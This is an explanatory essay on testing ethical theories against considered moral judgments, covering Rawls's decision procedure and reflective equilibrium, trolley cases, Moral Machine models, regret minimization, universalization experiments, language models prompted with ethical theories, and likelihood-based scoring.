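# Scoring ethical theories by how well they predict considered moral intuitions

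## What it means to test a moral theory against considered judgments

Moral philosophers usually test a general theory of right and wrong by comparing its verdicts with people's judgments about particular cases. If a theory implies that an act is permissible, but nearly everyone judges it wrong after careful thought, philosophers count that against the theory. The practice resembles curve-fitting in the sciences, with the theory as the curve and the judgments as the measurements. The political philosopher John Rawls worked out a detailed version in 1951. The method that developed from it, reflective equilibrium, is the dominant one in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. More recently, computer scientists have trained machine-learning models, such as Delphi, to predict moral judgments directly.

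A moral intuition is a judgment that something is right, wrong, better or worse, which seems true to a person even though they have not inferred it from a theory. A considered judgment is a moral judgment that a person makes calmly and confidently, knowing the relevant facts and having no personal stake in the answer. The two overlap a good deal, but a considered judgment may come at the end of long thought, a difference that critics often ignore.

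Most of the theories being tested belong to one of four families. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone equally. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they lead to a better outcome. Contractualists derive moral principles from what people would agree to under fair conditions. In *A Theory of Justice*, for example, Rawls (1971) looked for the principles that free and rational people would accept from a starting position of equality. Virtue ethicists begin with character and ask what a good person would do.

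### The transplant case

The standard example comes from *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985). Five patients will die today unless a surgeon finds organs for them. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has just come in for his yearly check-up, but he refuses when the surgeon asks for his organs. Everybody Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not cut him up anyway.

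A simple utilitarian theory gives the opposite answer, since one death is better than five. A utilitarian might object that people would stop going to check-ups if surgeons behaved like this, so the killing would do more harm than good in the long run. Kamm, in a Tanner Lecture on these cases, rules out this reply by stipulating that the killing does bring about the greater good and that the six people are alike in every morally relevant respect. The theory then implies that the operation is right, so it fails to predict what people judge.

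Thomson's "everybody" meant the people a philosopher happened to ask. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Gleichgerrcht and Young, 2013) reports responses to a version of the case from 508 volunteers in an online study. Of these, 421 (82.9%) rejected the transplant and 87 (17.1%) approved it, as the utilitarian theory predicts.

### Theories as curves

A theory's failure on one case is weak evidence against it until we test its rivals on the same cases. Philippa Foot, the British philosopher who started this line of examples, compared the surgeon with the driver of a runaway trolley (a tram). Five workmen are on the track ahead and one is on a side track, and the driver can only choose which way to steer. Everyone Thomson asked said the driver may turn toward the one. Foot explained the difference by arguing that killing is worse than letting die. The surgeon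 must choose between killing one person and letting five die, so he must not kill the one. The driver will kill someone whichever way he steers, so he may steer toward the one workman.

That explanation covers both cases, but Thomson then changed one detail. Suppose the driver has fainted and a bystander can throw a switch. Throwing it would kill one person, while doing nothing would only let five die, so Foot's principle forbids him to throw it. Thomson thought he may. She next tried Kant's idea that one must not use a person merely as a means. Her rough test was to imagine that the one person vanishes just before the act. The surgeon could then no longer save his five patients, so he was using the young man. The bystander could still save the workmen, so he was not using anybody. Kant's idea therefore fits all the cases so far. But in her next variant the side track loops back toward the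 five, and only the body of the one man, who is large, will stop the trolley from reaching them. The bystander now needs him, so by her test he is using him. Thomson still thought it permissible to turn the trolley, because a bit of extra track could hardly make a major moral difference.

| Case | Thomson's verdict on killing the one | Save the most lives | Killing is worse than letting die | Do not use a person as a means |
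|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | wrong | permissible (miss) | wrong | wrong |
| Trolley driver | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Bystander at the switch | permissible | permissible | wrong (miss) | permissible |
| Loop | permissible | permissible | wrong (miss) | wrong (miss) |

This example is a simple case of curve fitting. A theory is a rule that assigns a verdict to every case, including cases nobody has thought of yet, just as a curve has a height at every point, including points where nobody took a measurement. If *f*(*x*) is the theory's verdict on case *x*, and *y* is the verdict people reach, the crudest measure of fit is the share of cases in which *f*(*x*) = *y*. Here the scores are three out of four for saving the most lives, two out of four for Foot's principle and three out of four for the rule against using people. *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's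 writing on Bayesian Ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also compares this to curve fitting and treats intuitions as noisy data points.

The tie at three out of four is weak evidence. Four cases are very few, and a philosopher picked them because they cause trouble for particular principles. The data points also vary in quality. Thomson reports general agreement about the surgeon and the driver, but the verdicts on the bystander and the loop are her own, and she mentions that some people feel more discomfort about the loop. When Gleichgerrcht and Young asked 1,324 people about flipping the switch, 61.9% said they would flip it. A rule with enough special exceptions could also get all four cases right, but that would be no reason to trust it on a fifth (statisticians call this overfitting).

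### Why judgments serve as data at all

Later events can't confirm or refute a moral verdict the way they can a weather forecast. Suppose the surgeon refuses to operate and the five patients die. Their deaths confirm the medical prediction but don't show whether he should have operated, because both sides of that dispute had already agreed on all the facts.

Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that justifying moral principles requires appealing to human judgment of some kind, because the principles cannot be derived from morally neutral facts. The remaining questions are which judgments to use and how to use them.

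Rawls compared ethics with inductive logic, the study of how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. Nobody can check the rules for weighing evidence by observation alone, because interpreting the observations requires those rules. Logicians instead collect the judgments that sensible people make in science and daily life about what is credible, and look for principles that reproduce them. Rawls thought that if this method is respectable for induction, it is also respectable for ethics.

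Richard Brandt objected to this comparison in 1979, arguing that nobody had given any reason to think that more strongly held moral beliefs are more credible. A set of judgments could be perfectly coherent and still be false. T. M. Scanlon's later writing on Rawls suggests a reply, that the justification comes from the whole process of examining and revising judgments and not merely from someone holding them. The strength of this reply depends on how well the process removes error. Rawls's first attempt at the problem tried to do this mainly by restricting whose judgments to admit, and which ones.

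### Rawls's 1951 procedure

*Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls, 1951) begins by defining a competent moral judge. Such a judge has at least normal intelligence and knows what an ordinary intelligent person knows about the world, plus the facts of the case. The judge is also reasonable, which means being willing to follow evidence, look for reasons on both sides, reconsider, and allow for their own prejudices. Finally, the judge understands the conflicting interests sympathetically, through experience or imagination, and weighs each as carefully as if it were their own.

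Rawls insisted that this definition not mention the conclusions a judge reaches. He wanted to recommend a principle on the ground that competent judges seem to apply it without thinking of it, and this would be circular if judges had to accept the principle to count as competent. He also wanted to rule out the ideologue's claim that only one race or class has moral insight.

Even competent people judge badly at times, so Rawls next filters the judgments. One of them counts as considered only if it meets seven conditions:

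1. The judge is safe from the foreseeable consequences of the verdict, such as punishment for deciding the wrong way.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from it personally.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that is not especially hard.
4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
5. The judge feels certain.
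6. Competent judges at other times and places have, by and large, decided similar cases the same way.
7. The judge did not reach the verdict by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

The ban on applying principles also guards against circularity. If a convinced utilitarian counts the lives and approves the transplant, that judgment is no evidence for utilitarianism, because it was derived from the theory. Judges may still apply common-sense rules such as keeping promises. A case like the switch would have trouble meeting the stability condition, since more than a third of respondents dissented. However, Rawls set no threshold for agreement, and nobody had screened those respondents for competence.

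The most surprising condition is that the cases be real, which excludes every hypothetical, including the transplant. Rawls wanted judgments on problems that people know and have had the chance to think about. Few philosophers have kept to this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists trolley problems and experience machines among the normal materials of the method. In 1971 Rawls gave a shorter list of conditions, which are confidence and the ability, opportunity and desire to judge correctly, and the transplant verdict can meet them. An invented case can isolate a single factor, much as a laboratory experiment does, but dropping the older condition means relying on verdicts about situations that nobody answering has ever been in.

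After collecting the judgments, the next task is to find what Rawls calls an explication, a set of principles that would lead a competent person who applied them intelligently and consistently to the same verdict in each case that the judges reached without them. An explication fails only if it contradicts some considered judgment or doesn't cover it. Rawls also asks for as few principles as possible, since a separate principle for each case would achieve nothing, and he wants them stated in language an average competent person can understand.

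Matching considered judgments is only the first of Rawls's grounds for accepting a principle. It carries weight because individual quirks tend to cancel out over many judges and cases. People should also come to accept the principle through open discussion. It should settle disputed and new cases in a way that competent judges find acceptable afterwards. Rawls's example is the long argument over punishment, and he compares this test to the demand that a scientific theory predict facts that were unknown when it was proposed. Finally, people should sometimes keep the principle and reject a judgment that conflicts with it. For example, people often blame someone for a trait that person could not have changed even by choosing to. When shown that this conflicts with a rule against such blame, many decide on reflection that the rule is right and their judgment was wrong. Rawls hopes to find a cause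 for such mistakes, such as a false factual belief or a narrow bias, but he does not insist on one.

Rawls tried the method on one example, the Inquisition, which defended itself by claiming that heretics gravely harm others by increasing the number of the damned. One of his proposed principles allows interference with a person's claims only where evidence, by ordinary inductive standards, supports the expectation of harm to someone else's claims. No such evidence existed, so by this principle the Inquisition was unjust. Rawls chose a case where the verdict is hardly in doubt because he thought illustrations should come from settled moral decisions. He expected to find principles that work for limited areas of judgment long before anyone has a complete set.

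### Reflective equilibrium

In 1951, Rawls treated a principle's ability to overrule some judgments as one test among several. By 1971 he had made it central. Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by revising principles, considered judgments, or both until they agree.

In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that match their initial judgments and adjusts the few judgments that don't fit. The resulting principles describe the person's existing moral sense, much as a grammar describes how someone already speaks. In wide reflective equilibrium, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about matters like human psychology or what a person is, and may give up any judgment. For example, someone drawn to utilitarianism but appalled by the transplant case would probably reach narrow equilibrium by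 adding a rule against killing patients. In seeking wide equilibrium, they might instead drop utilitarianism or conclude, after considering all the arguments, that the surgeon should operate. Rawls and most of those who followed him prefer the wide form, though Rawls doubted that anyone could complete it.

A moral philosopher may revise the judgments a theory is tested against, whereas an astronomer cannot revise the orbit of Mars. This raises an obvious worry that a theory could be made to fit perfectly by discarding the judgments that conflict with it. Defenders reply that the revision must be sincere, so that the person really comes to see the old judgment as mistaken. Catherine Elgin gives initial judgments a presumption in their favour, so they can be given up only for a reason. To prevent double counting, Norman Daniels adds that background theories lend principles further support only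 if they rest on different judgments from the ones that already support those principles.

Peter Singer still finds wide reflective equilibrium "close to vacuous", because its defenders can treat any criticism as one more consideration to weigh. Scanlon grants much of this, but replies that the method does rule out privileging or excluding any class of judgments in advance. That is a fair defence of the method as a way of making up one's mind, but a weaker defence of it as a way of scoring theories, because a score is informative only if someone has fixed which judgments count and whether they count as they stood before or after revision.

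The choice of starting judgments can decide which theory wins, as an example from Knight shows. Two principles, P and Q, each imply verdicts on the same ten cases. A person agrees with all ten of P's verdicts, but only weakly. The same person is completely confident of one of Q's verdicts and has no confidence in the other nine. If weakly held judgments are discarded at the start, as Rawls proposed, Q wins because only Q matches the one judgment that remains. Knight finds that bizarre and would include the weak judgments. P then wins in many versions of the case. If the firm judgment has a weight of 1, the ten weak ones together outweigh it if each has a weight above 0.1. Weighting judgments by confidence seems better than using a cut-off, although somebody then has to choose the weights.

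Michael DePaul distinguishes a conservative version of the method from a radical one. On the conservative version, a person's initial judgments and degrees of confidence determine every later revision, and DePaul remarks that "perhaps a machine" could do the remaining work. On the radical version, which he and Knight both favour, new experience can change a person's judgments in ways the starting point did not fix. Knight's example is a white middle-class man who watches a film about the lives of black working-class women and comes away with views that could not have been calculated from his earlier opinions.

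### Three things a theory might predict

So far "predicting judgments" has covered three different targets, and a theory can hit one of them while missing the others.

A moral theory can be tested on how well it predicts what people say when asked, which is a matter for psychology. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) reports that a large set of responses to moral dilemmas, collected over the web, was consistent with the principle of double effect, which says roughly that one may cause harm as a side effect of doing good but not as the means to it. People need not know the principle that fits their answers. *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) reports three experiments with 125 subjects, who largely agreed about which acts were permissible but gave widely different principles to explain their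 verdicts. Those principles failed to account for the verdicts. A good theory of what people say should also predict who dissents. Gleichgerrcht and Young found that the 17% who approved the transplant scored lower on a measure of empathic concern (warmth and compassion for others), averaging 19.9 against 24.5 for the rest. That result is valuable to psychologists, but it doesn't help answer whether the surgeon may operate.

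A theory might instead describe what people would judge after reflection, once they had the facts, had heard the arguments and had dealt with their own inconsistencies. These judgments are the target of reflective equilibrium, which Rawls described in 1974 as "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. It is an unusual kind of psychology because perhaps nobody has reached the state it describes. Surveys of first reactions are at best indirect evidence about that state. A theory that fits those reactions badly might still describe what people would judge after reflection, and defenders of utilitarianism who accept the transplant verdict as a drawback often hope that their theory does.

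The remaining target is what is right. Claims about it are normative, while claims about the other two are descriptive, since they concern what people judge or would judge to be right. Philosophers disagree about how far apart the targets are. Moral realists think there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, so even fully reflective judgments could be wrong. The realist David Brink holds that reflective equilibrium can still provide evidence about those facts. Constructivists, including the later Rawls, think a suitable procedure of reasoning produces sound principles, so careful reflection can differ much less from what is right. Anti-realists who deny that there are any moral truths can aim only at the two descriptive targets.

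Suppose a pollster had asked the free citizens of a slaveholding city about slavery. A theory fitted to their answers might have predicted the next thousand answers almost without error. It would have been much less reliable at predicting what those citizens would have judged after giving the slaves the fair hearing that Rawls's conditions require, and it would have been false as an account of whether slavery was permissible.

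## Turning a moral theory into predictions

Nobody can score a theory against these targets until it gives a verdict on each case, and the theories philosophers defend often don't. Even in Thomson's transplant case, utilitarianism gives an easy answer only if the six people are alike in every way that matters. If a car must hit either a child or two pensioners, a utilitarian needs to know how much well-being each would have if they survived. A deontologist who recognises duties not to kill, to keep promises and to help people in need has to decide how much each duty weighs when two conflict. Every number or exception added at this stage is a free parameter, a part of the theory that can be adjusted to match the data.

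Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, had to make these choices openly when they wrote six theories in a form that a computer could apply to dilemmas about self-driving cars. Three of the six are versions of utilitarianism. The car should save the most lives of any kind under "sentient" utilitarianism, the most human lives under "classical" utilitarianism, and the most years of human life under "hedonistic" utilitarianism. If the choice is between two dogs and a man, the sentient version favors the dogs. To calculate years of life, the paper assumes that everyone lives to 85 and, because the data gave only rough age groups, that children are 10, adults 35 and seniors 60. Suppose the car must hit either one child or two seniors. The classical version favors the two seniors, but the hedonistic version favors the child, who has 75 years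 left while the seniors have 50 between them.

Kuilman and colleagues had to make just as many decisions for their deontological theories. One of these theories, for instance, requires the car to save pedestrians who are crossing legally. It doesn't settle cases where both groups are crossing on red, so the researchers count those cases as ambiguous. They left out virtue ethics because they thought it too hard to formalise. They warn that their results depend heavily on how they worded each principle.

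### The Moral Machine models

The dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decide whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable accident. The game collected roughly forty million decisions from people in more than two hundred countries. Its twenty character types include men, girls, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. The dilemmas also vary which group the car is heading for and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

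Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They assumed that players give each side a value and tend to save the side with the higher one. In the model they call "Utilitarian", the value of a side is the sum of its members' utilities:

*v* = Σ *u*ᵢ*l*ᵢ

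Here *u*ᵢ is the utility of one kind of character, such as a girl or a dog, and *l*ᵢ is the number of that kind on the side. In the "Deontological" model, only principles count:

*v* = Σ λₘ*f*ₘ

Each *f*ₘ is 1 if principle *m* applies to the side and 0 if it doesn't, and λₘ is the principle's strength. One principle lowers a side's value if the car would have to swerve to save it, and the other lowers it if the side's pedestrians are crossing illegally. The "Hybrid" model adds the two sums, which gives it 22 free parameters (20 utilities and 2 penalties).

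A formula called the softmax rule then turns values into choices. If *L* and *R* are the values of the left and right sides, the predicted share of players who save the left side is:

P(save left) = eᴸ / (eᴸ + eᴿ)

When the two values are equal the prediction is 50%, and it moves toward 0 or 100% as they draw apart.

In one dilemma, a car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and could swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. The illustrative values here are 0.9 for the woman and 0.1 for the cat, with penalties of 1.0 for crossing illegally and 0.15 for needing the car to swerve. Both penalties apply to saving the woman, so that option has a value of 0.9 − 1.0 − 0.15 = −0.25, while saving the cat has a value of 0.1. The predicted share of people who save the woman is e^(−0.25) / (e^(−0.25) + e^(0.1)) ≈ 0.78 / (0.78 + 1.11), or about 41%.

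These weights are made up, but the result is close to a real one. In an earlier version of the study, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), a model with the same 22 features predicted that 41.1% of players would save the woman in this dilemma, but 77.9% did.

Agrawal and colleagues also trained a neural network, a flexible program with no moral theory built in, on the same information to see how much of the players' behaviour was predictable at all. They fitted every model on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest.

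| Model | Fitted weights | Correct on held-out judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 2 | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | 20 | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 22 | 75.6% |
| Neural network | over 3,000 | 76.8% |

No model could come near 100% accuracy, because players disagree about the same dilemma. Even a table built from all the recorded answers to every dilemma correctly predicts only 80.4% of them.

Neither label in the table fits the philosophers' theory very well, so the table shouldn't be read as a win for utilitarianism over deontology. Utilitarians count everyone's well-being equally and would work out the values from facts about welfare before looking at anybody's answers. The "Utilitarian" model learned its values from the players, so if players prefer executives to homeless people, the model gives executives a higher utility.

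In the earlier version of the study, which used about 12.5 million decisions, a model that gave every character the same weight, animals included, was right only 57.1% of the time. A model with one weight for all humans and another for all animals reached 63.0%. A model with twenty free weights reached 73.2%, so about ten points came from valuing some people's lives above others'. A utilitarian can defend some of these preferences, since a girl has more years ahead of her than an old man, but a preference for executives is much harder to defend.

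The low scores of the stricter models don't clearly refute utilitarianism either. The game's designers often varied one attribute, such as age or sex, while keeping the numbers on both sides equal. An equal-weight theory ranks both choices equally in those cases, so the model can do no better than chance. The game also makes every player pick one of two options, so players who think either choice is permissible can't say so.

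The "Deontological" model is an even poorer stand-in. It doesn't contain a duty to help people or any rule for preferring humans to animals, and probably no deontologist has ever held a theory so thin. Its 63.0% accuracy is what two penalties achieve by themselves. Comparing the utilitarian and hybrid models is more informative. Adding the same two penalties to the utilitarian model raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.6%, which is decent evidence that players cared about more than who would die.

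The softmax rule also comes from psychology and economics, and no moral theory implies it. A theory can imply that the car should spare the woman without implying what share of people will agree. Multiplying every weight in the worked example by ten would keep the ranking of the two sides the same but lower the predicted share from 41% to 3%. The overall size of the weights therefore describes how consistently people choose, which has no bearing on what is right.

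### Correcting a theory against the network

The hybrid model was 1.2 points behind the network, so it was missing something predictable. Researchers normally look for what is missing by listing the dilemmas where the model's predictions are furthest from the data. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this works badly in a very large dataset, because the largest gaps often come from errors in the data.

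Let *f* be the true share of people who would make a given choice in a dilemma, and let *y* = *f* + ε be the share in the data, where ε is noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². Let *g* be the theory's prediction. Writing E for the average over dilemmas, the average squared gap between data and theory is:

E[(*y* − *g*)²] = E[(*f* − *g*)²] + σ²

The first term on the right is the theory's real error, and the second is noise, which no improvement to the theory can remove. If the real error is 0.01 and the noise variance is 0.04, noise accounts for four fifths of the measured gap. Picking out the largest gaps makes this worse, because it tends to select the dilemmas where ε happened to be large.

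Now replace the data with the network's prediction, *n*:

E[(*n* − *g*)²] = E[(*f* − *g*)²] + 2E[(*f* − *g*)(*n* − *f*)] + E[(*n* − *f*)²]

The last term is the network's own error, and the middle term depends on how closely the network's errors correlate with the theory's. If these two terms add up to less than σ², the network is a better guide to the theory's mistakes than the data are. A network's error shrinks as it trains on more data, while the noise in each data point stays the same, so a large enough dataset will satisfy the condition. Nobody can observe *f* directly, so Agrawal and colleagues, as a rule of thumb, trusted the network once it predicted better than the theory did. With datasets the size of a laboratory experiment, the simple models still predicted better than the network.

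They call the method scientific regret minimization. "Regret" here means error on cases that were predictable, as shown by the network's success with them.

The largest disagreement between the hybrid model and the data shows why the researchers didn't trust the data. A car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the records, 99.4% of the 649 people who faced this dilemma chose to kill the humans. The hybrid model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. The researchers then found 44 very similar dilemmas, and in each of them between 11.3% and 25.5% of players killed the humans. A theorist who accepted the 649 responses would have looked for a principle to explain why people would sacrifice these four humans to save the animals.

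These responses are probably not noise in the usual sense of independent errors that average out. If the true share were 17%, a sample of 649 people would normally land within about three percentage points of it. Something must have affected nearly all the records at once, perhaps a fault in how the game stored them. The network's predictions did not reproduce the fault because it was trained on thousands of similar dilemmas where nothing had gone wrong. They would have reproduced a prejudice that players showed in all of those dilemmas, since a consistent prejudice is predictable.

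The largest disagreements between the hybrid model and the network were much easier to interpret. Many were like the case of the pregnant woman and the cat, where the penalties for swerving and illegal crossing together outweighed the difference between a human and an animal. The researchers added principles that put humans before animals and favour the young over the old. After four rounds of such additions, the model matched the network at 76.8%, although by then it had about two hundred weights. An automatic search that started from 1,562 features, including combinations of two or three characters, missed patterns that people had found by reading through the errors, and it never got above 75.9%.

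Agrawal and colleagues tested three of the patterns in new experiments, for which they recruited 2,086 people online and registered their predictions in advance.

In the first experiment, participants chose whether to save a dog or a human. When the car was heading for a human who was crossing legally, 89% saved an ordinary man but 65% saved a criminal. Participants saved criminals significantly less often than the other humans in all eighteen comparisons.

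The second pattern concerned children who cross illegally. In the Moral Machine data, players were more forgiving of a child alone than of a child with an adult, as if children were too young to be responsible. In the new experiment, three of the four differences that the researchers predicted were statistically significant, and the researchers count the pattern as confirmed. However, their table of results shows the opposite difference. In one illegal crossing, 71% of participants saved the child who was with an adult and 64% saved the child alone, compared with 52% and 64% in the original game. The experiment contradicts the pattern unless two column headings are swapped.

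The remaining experiment tested how people judge pedestrians when there is no crossing signal. When the car was heading for a man, with a woman on the other side, 14% saved the man, well below 25%, the midpoint between the figures for legal and illegal crossing. When the car was heading for the woman, 55% saved her, close to the midpoint of 50%. People seem to give the benefit of the doubt to those they already prefer to save. All eight predictions in this experiment held up.

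However, improving the fit moved the model further from any theory a philosopher would defend. To predict players well, the researchers had to add a rule that denies criminals the priority over animals that other humans get. A utilitarian or a Kantian would say the players are mistaken to treat criminals this way. A philosopher could still use the same method on a theory of right and wrong, but would have to judge each suggested revision on its merits.

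Later researchers have automated the step of reading through the errors. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, used Centaur, a model trained on a large collection of psychology experiments, in place of a specially trained network. They gave a language model the code of a simple theory and the cases where Centaur did better, and asked it to rewrite the code. After five rounds, the theories fit the data nearly as well as Centaur, and the best fit slightly better. The paper that presents Centaur, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, also describes using it to refine a theory this way. Participants in the regret-minimization study used expert ratings to guess which of two fictitious products was better, so we can't yet assume that the procedure would find sensible moral principles.

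### Moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail derives verdicts without numerical weights. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007) he suggests that people are intuitive lawyers. When they hear about a case, they unconsciously work out what the person did, intended and merely foresaw, and then apply rules much like those of criminal law. He argues that a very large class of trolley cases can be explained by two rules, a prohibition on intentional battery (roughly, harmful contact without consent) and the principle of double effect.

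The surgeon in the transplant case intends to cut the young man open as a means of saving the five, so the rules forbid the operation. The bystander at the switch also fatally injures someone, but only as a side effect of diverting the trolley, so double effect can permit turning it. Mikhail's book presents this as a formal model, which defines acts, circumstances and intentions and applies a separate set of rules to them.

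The model can still be adjusted, because someone must decide how to describe each case. In the loop case, the trolley will stop only if it hits the large man. If hitting him counts as the means of saving the five, the rules forbid turning the trolley and the model misses Thomson's verdict. A modeller could match her verdict by describing the collision as a side effect. Choosing the description after learning the verdict amounts to adjusting a free parameter, even if it isn't a number. The rules also sort acts only into permitted and forbidden, so unlike the softmax rule, they can't predict that about 62% of people would flip the switch.

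According to *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, a critical paper, the principles of Mikhail's theory must correctly yield people's intuitions and not merely list them, which is much the same demand that Rawls made of an explication. This is a standard for a theory of what people judge. Still, philosophers do defend double effect, and Mikhail's model uses the principle in a form they would recognise. If the model predicts well, they can fairly claim that the principle matches ordinary judgments, but they still need an argument that intentions affect what is right.

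### What if everyone felt free to do that?

Some philosophical theories judge an act by imagining that it became general practice. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a model and tested it against several rivals. The model considers what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do the act. By this test, becoming a dentist is fine, because most people don't want to be dentists. Considering what would happen if everyone actually did it would make becoming a dentist wrong, since a society made up entirely of dentists would collapse.

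Let *U*(*n*) be the total welfare when *n* people act, and let *k* be the number who would act if they felt free to. The model is:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ[*U*(0) − *U*(*k*)] + β))

The parameter τ sets how much a loss of welfare matters, and β sets how lenient people are when there is no loss.

In the main experiment, John is one of the vacationers fishing in a lake. A powerful new hook does no harm if fewer than three people use it, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version the others have no interest in it, and in the other they would all like to use it but hold back because they worry about the fish. John's act has the same consequences in both versions, so a model based on actual outcomes predicts no difference. But 76% of participants found it acceptable for John to use the hook when nobody else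 was interested, and only 44% did when everyone was.

If we count the loss of the fish as 1 unit of welfare, setting τ to 1.39 and β to −1.15 reproduces both percentages exactly. This match is unimpressive because two free parameters can almost always match two numbers. A later test was much harder to pass because it used the same τ and β for six different numbers of interested people and two different danger points. Acceptability dropped mainly around the danger point in both conditions, as the model predicts.

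However, Levine and colleagues fitted the model only to the 27% of participants whose answers changed with the number of people interested in using the hook. Another 55% always found the hook acceptable, and 18% never did. They don't claim that universalization is the main way people make moral judgments, and on these figures most participants weren't using it even in a case designed to bring it out.

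One of their results bears on philosophy. Some followers of Kant think that an act is wrong if everyone's doing it would defeat the agent's own purpose. One experiment tested whether people reason this way. In it, John has a tour boat and a new motor oil that would kill the fish if too many people used it. Losing the fish would hurt the fishermen but not John's business, so everyone's using the oil would not defeat his purpose. People still judged him much as before. About 71% approved when the fishermen had no interest in the oil and 42% when they did, which suggests that people were thinking about everyone's welfare.

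So the self-defeat version of Kant's test predicts these judgments badly, although a Kantian could reply that it was never meant to describe how people think. Contractualists could claim the result as support, and so could rule utilitarians, who favour the rules that would produce the most well-being if everyone followed them. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of research on agreement-based moral thinking, treats universalization as a way of working out what everyone could agree to. Levine and colleagues accept that they can't yet tell these interpretations apart, and measuring fit can't decide between theories that make the same predictions.

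### Language models told to apply a theory

Researchers can now describe a theory to a language model in ordinary words, instead of writing equations, and use the model's verdicts as predictions. This makes it easy to get a prediction for any case that someone can describe in a sentence. But the predictions may come from a theory quite different from the one named in the instructions.

*Rethinking Machine Ethics* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4, then a leading model, short instructions for three philosophical theories. For justice, GPT-4 had to consider impartiality and what people deserve. For deontology, it had to check whether an act violated the duties or constraints in the scenario. For utilitarianism, it had to "analyze the pleasantness of the action result to the person in the scenario".

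No utilitarian would accept that last instruction, since it considers only one person. In one example, someone thinks a roommate should help pay for the internet even for the time she was away. GPT-4's "utilitarian" analysis was that this might not be very pleasant for the roommate. It left out the person who would otherwise pay her share.

The researchers tested GPT-4 on parts of ETHICS, a collection of scenarios with human labels in which some parts are built around particular theories. Accuracy rose in each case when the instructions named the matching theory:

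| Part of ETHICS | GPT-4 with no theory | GPT-4 with the matching theory |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | 77.0% | 81.5% |
| Deontology | 59.0% | 88.5% |
| Utilitarianism | 64.5% | 82.0% |

These figures show that GPT-4 could follow the instructions, but not that any of the theories predicts moral judgments well in general, because the people who built each part of the collection had the corresponding theory in mind. Zhou and colleagues also couldn't rule out that GPT-4 had seen the test questions during training.

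The theory of dyadic morality, a psychological theory that explains moral judgment by perceived harm, best predicted how people had labelled everyday scenarios by their own moral sense, scoring 86.8%. But the instructions for this theory began by asking whether someone would find the scenario unacceptable or out of line with their cultural norms, which is very nearly the question the labellers had answered. Instructions for applying utilitarianism can't include that question without abandoning the theory, so the comparison was hardly fair to the philosophical theories.

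*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combined the verdicts of several language models judging from a deontological or utilitarian perspective, and compared them with the verdicts of human annotators judging from the same perspective. On the cases that annotators found clearest, the two agreed 67.5% of the time for deontology and 77.9% for utilitarianism. Over all cases, agreement fell to 56.3% and 60.8%, where guessing would give around 50%. If people and models disagree this often about what a theory implies, a theory may score low only because somebody applied it badly.

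*Where Paths Split* (2026) includes a prompt that gives deontology and utilitarianism percentage weights and instructs the model to settle close cases in favour of the heavier one. A researcher could tune those weights until the model's verdicts matched almost any set of judgments reasonably well. The result would be a hybrid like the one fitted to the Moral Machine, but nobody could specify how the model uses a weight of 70%.

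*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) sorts the reasons a model gives into sixteen types, some typical of deontology and others of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. The reasoning that models wrote before answering leaned toward deontology. This method shows which considerations a model mentions, but not what either theory implies about the case.

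*MoReBench* (2025) treats the theories more carefully. One part divides 150 scenarios equally among five specific positions, such as Jeremy Bentham's act utilitarianism and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. For each scenario, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least twenty criteria for good reasoning within the assigned theory, and a second expert reviewed them. Models leaned toward Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's deontology, which the paper suggests may be a side effect of how developers train them.

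Criteria like these could help with the problem shared by all of this work, because they record what a theory's experts think it requires in a case before anyone compares that with public opinion. But *MoReBench* uses the theory to grade the language model. To score the theory itself, someone would have to take a model that passes, collect its verdicts on new cases, and compare them with the considered judgments of people who were not applying any theory.

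## Measuring fit without rewarding flexibility

Counting how many of a theory's verdicts match people's judgments, as in the trolley table, ignores how confidently the theory predicts, and a theorist can nearly always raise the count by adding exceptions. Statisticians have tools for both problems, though they mostly developed them for datasets much larger than the handful of cases in a philosophy paper.

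### Matches and likelihood

About 62% of respondents said they would flip the switch in the bystander case. Suppose one model predicts that 62% of people will say so and another predicts 99%. Both pick the majority's answer, so counting matches can't separate them. The likelihood can. This is the probability a model assigned to the answers people went on to give, and researchers usually report its natural logarithm, ln *L*. If 62 people say yes and 38 say no, the two models score:

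62 ln 0.62 + 38 ln 0.38 ≈ −66

62 ln 0.99 + 38 ln 0.01 ≈ −176

Scores closer to zero are better. The overconfident model loses heavily on the 38 people it had almost ruled out.

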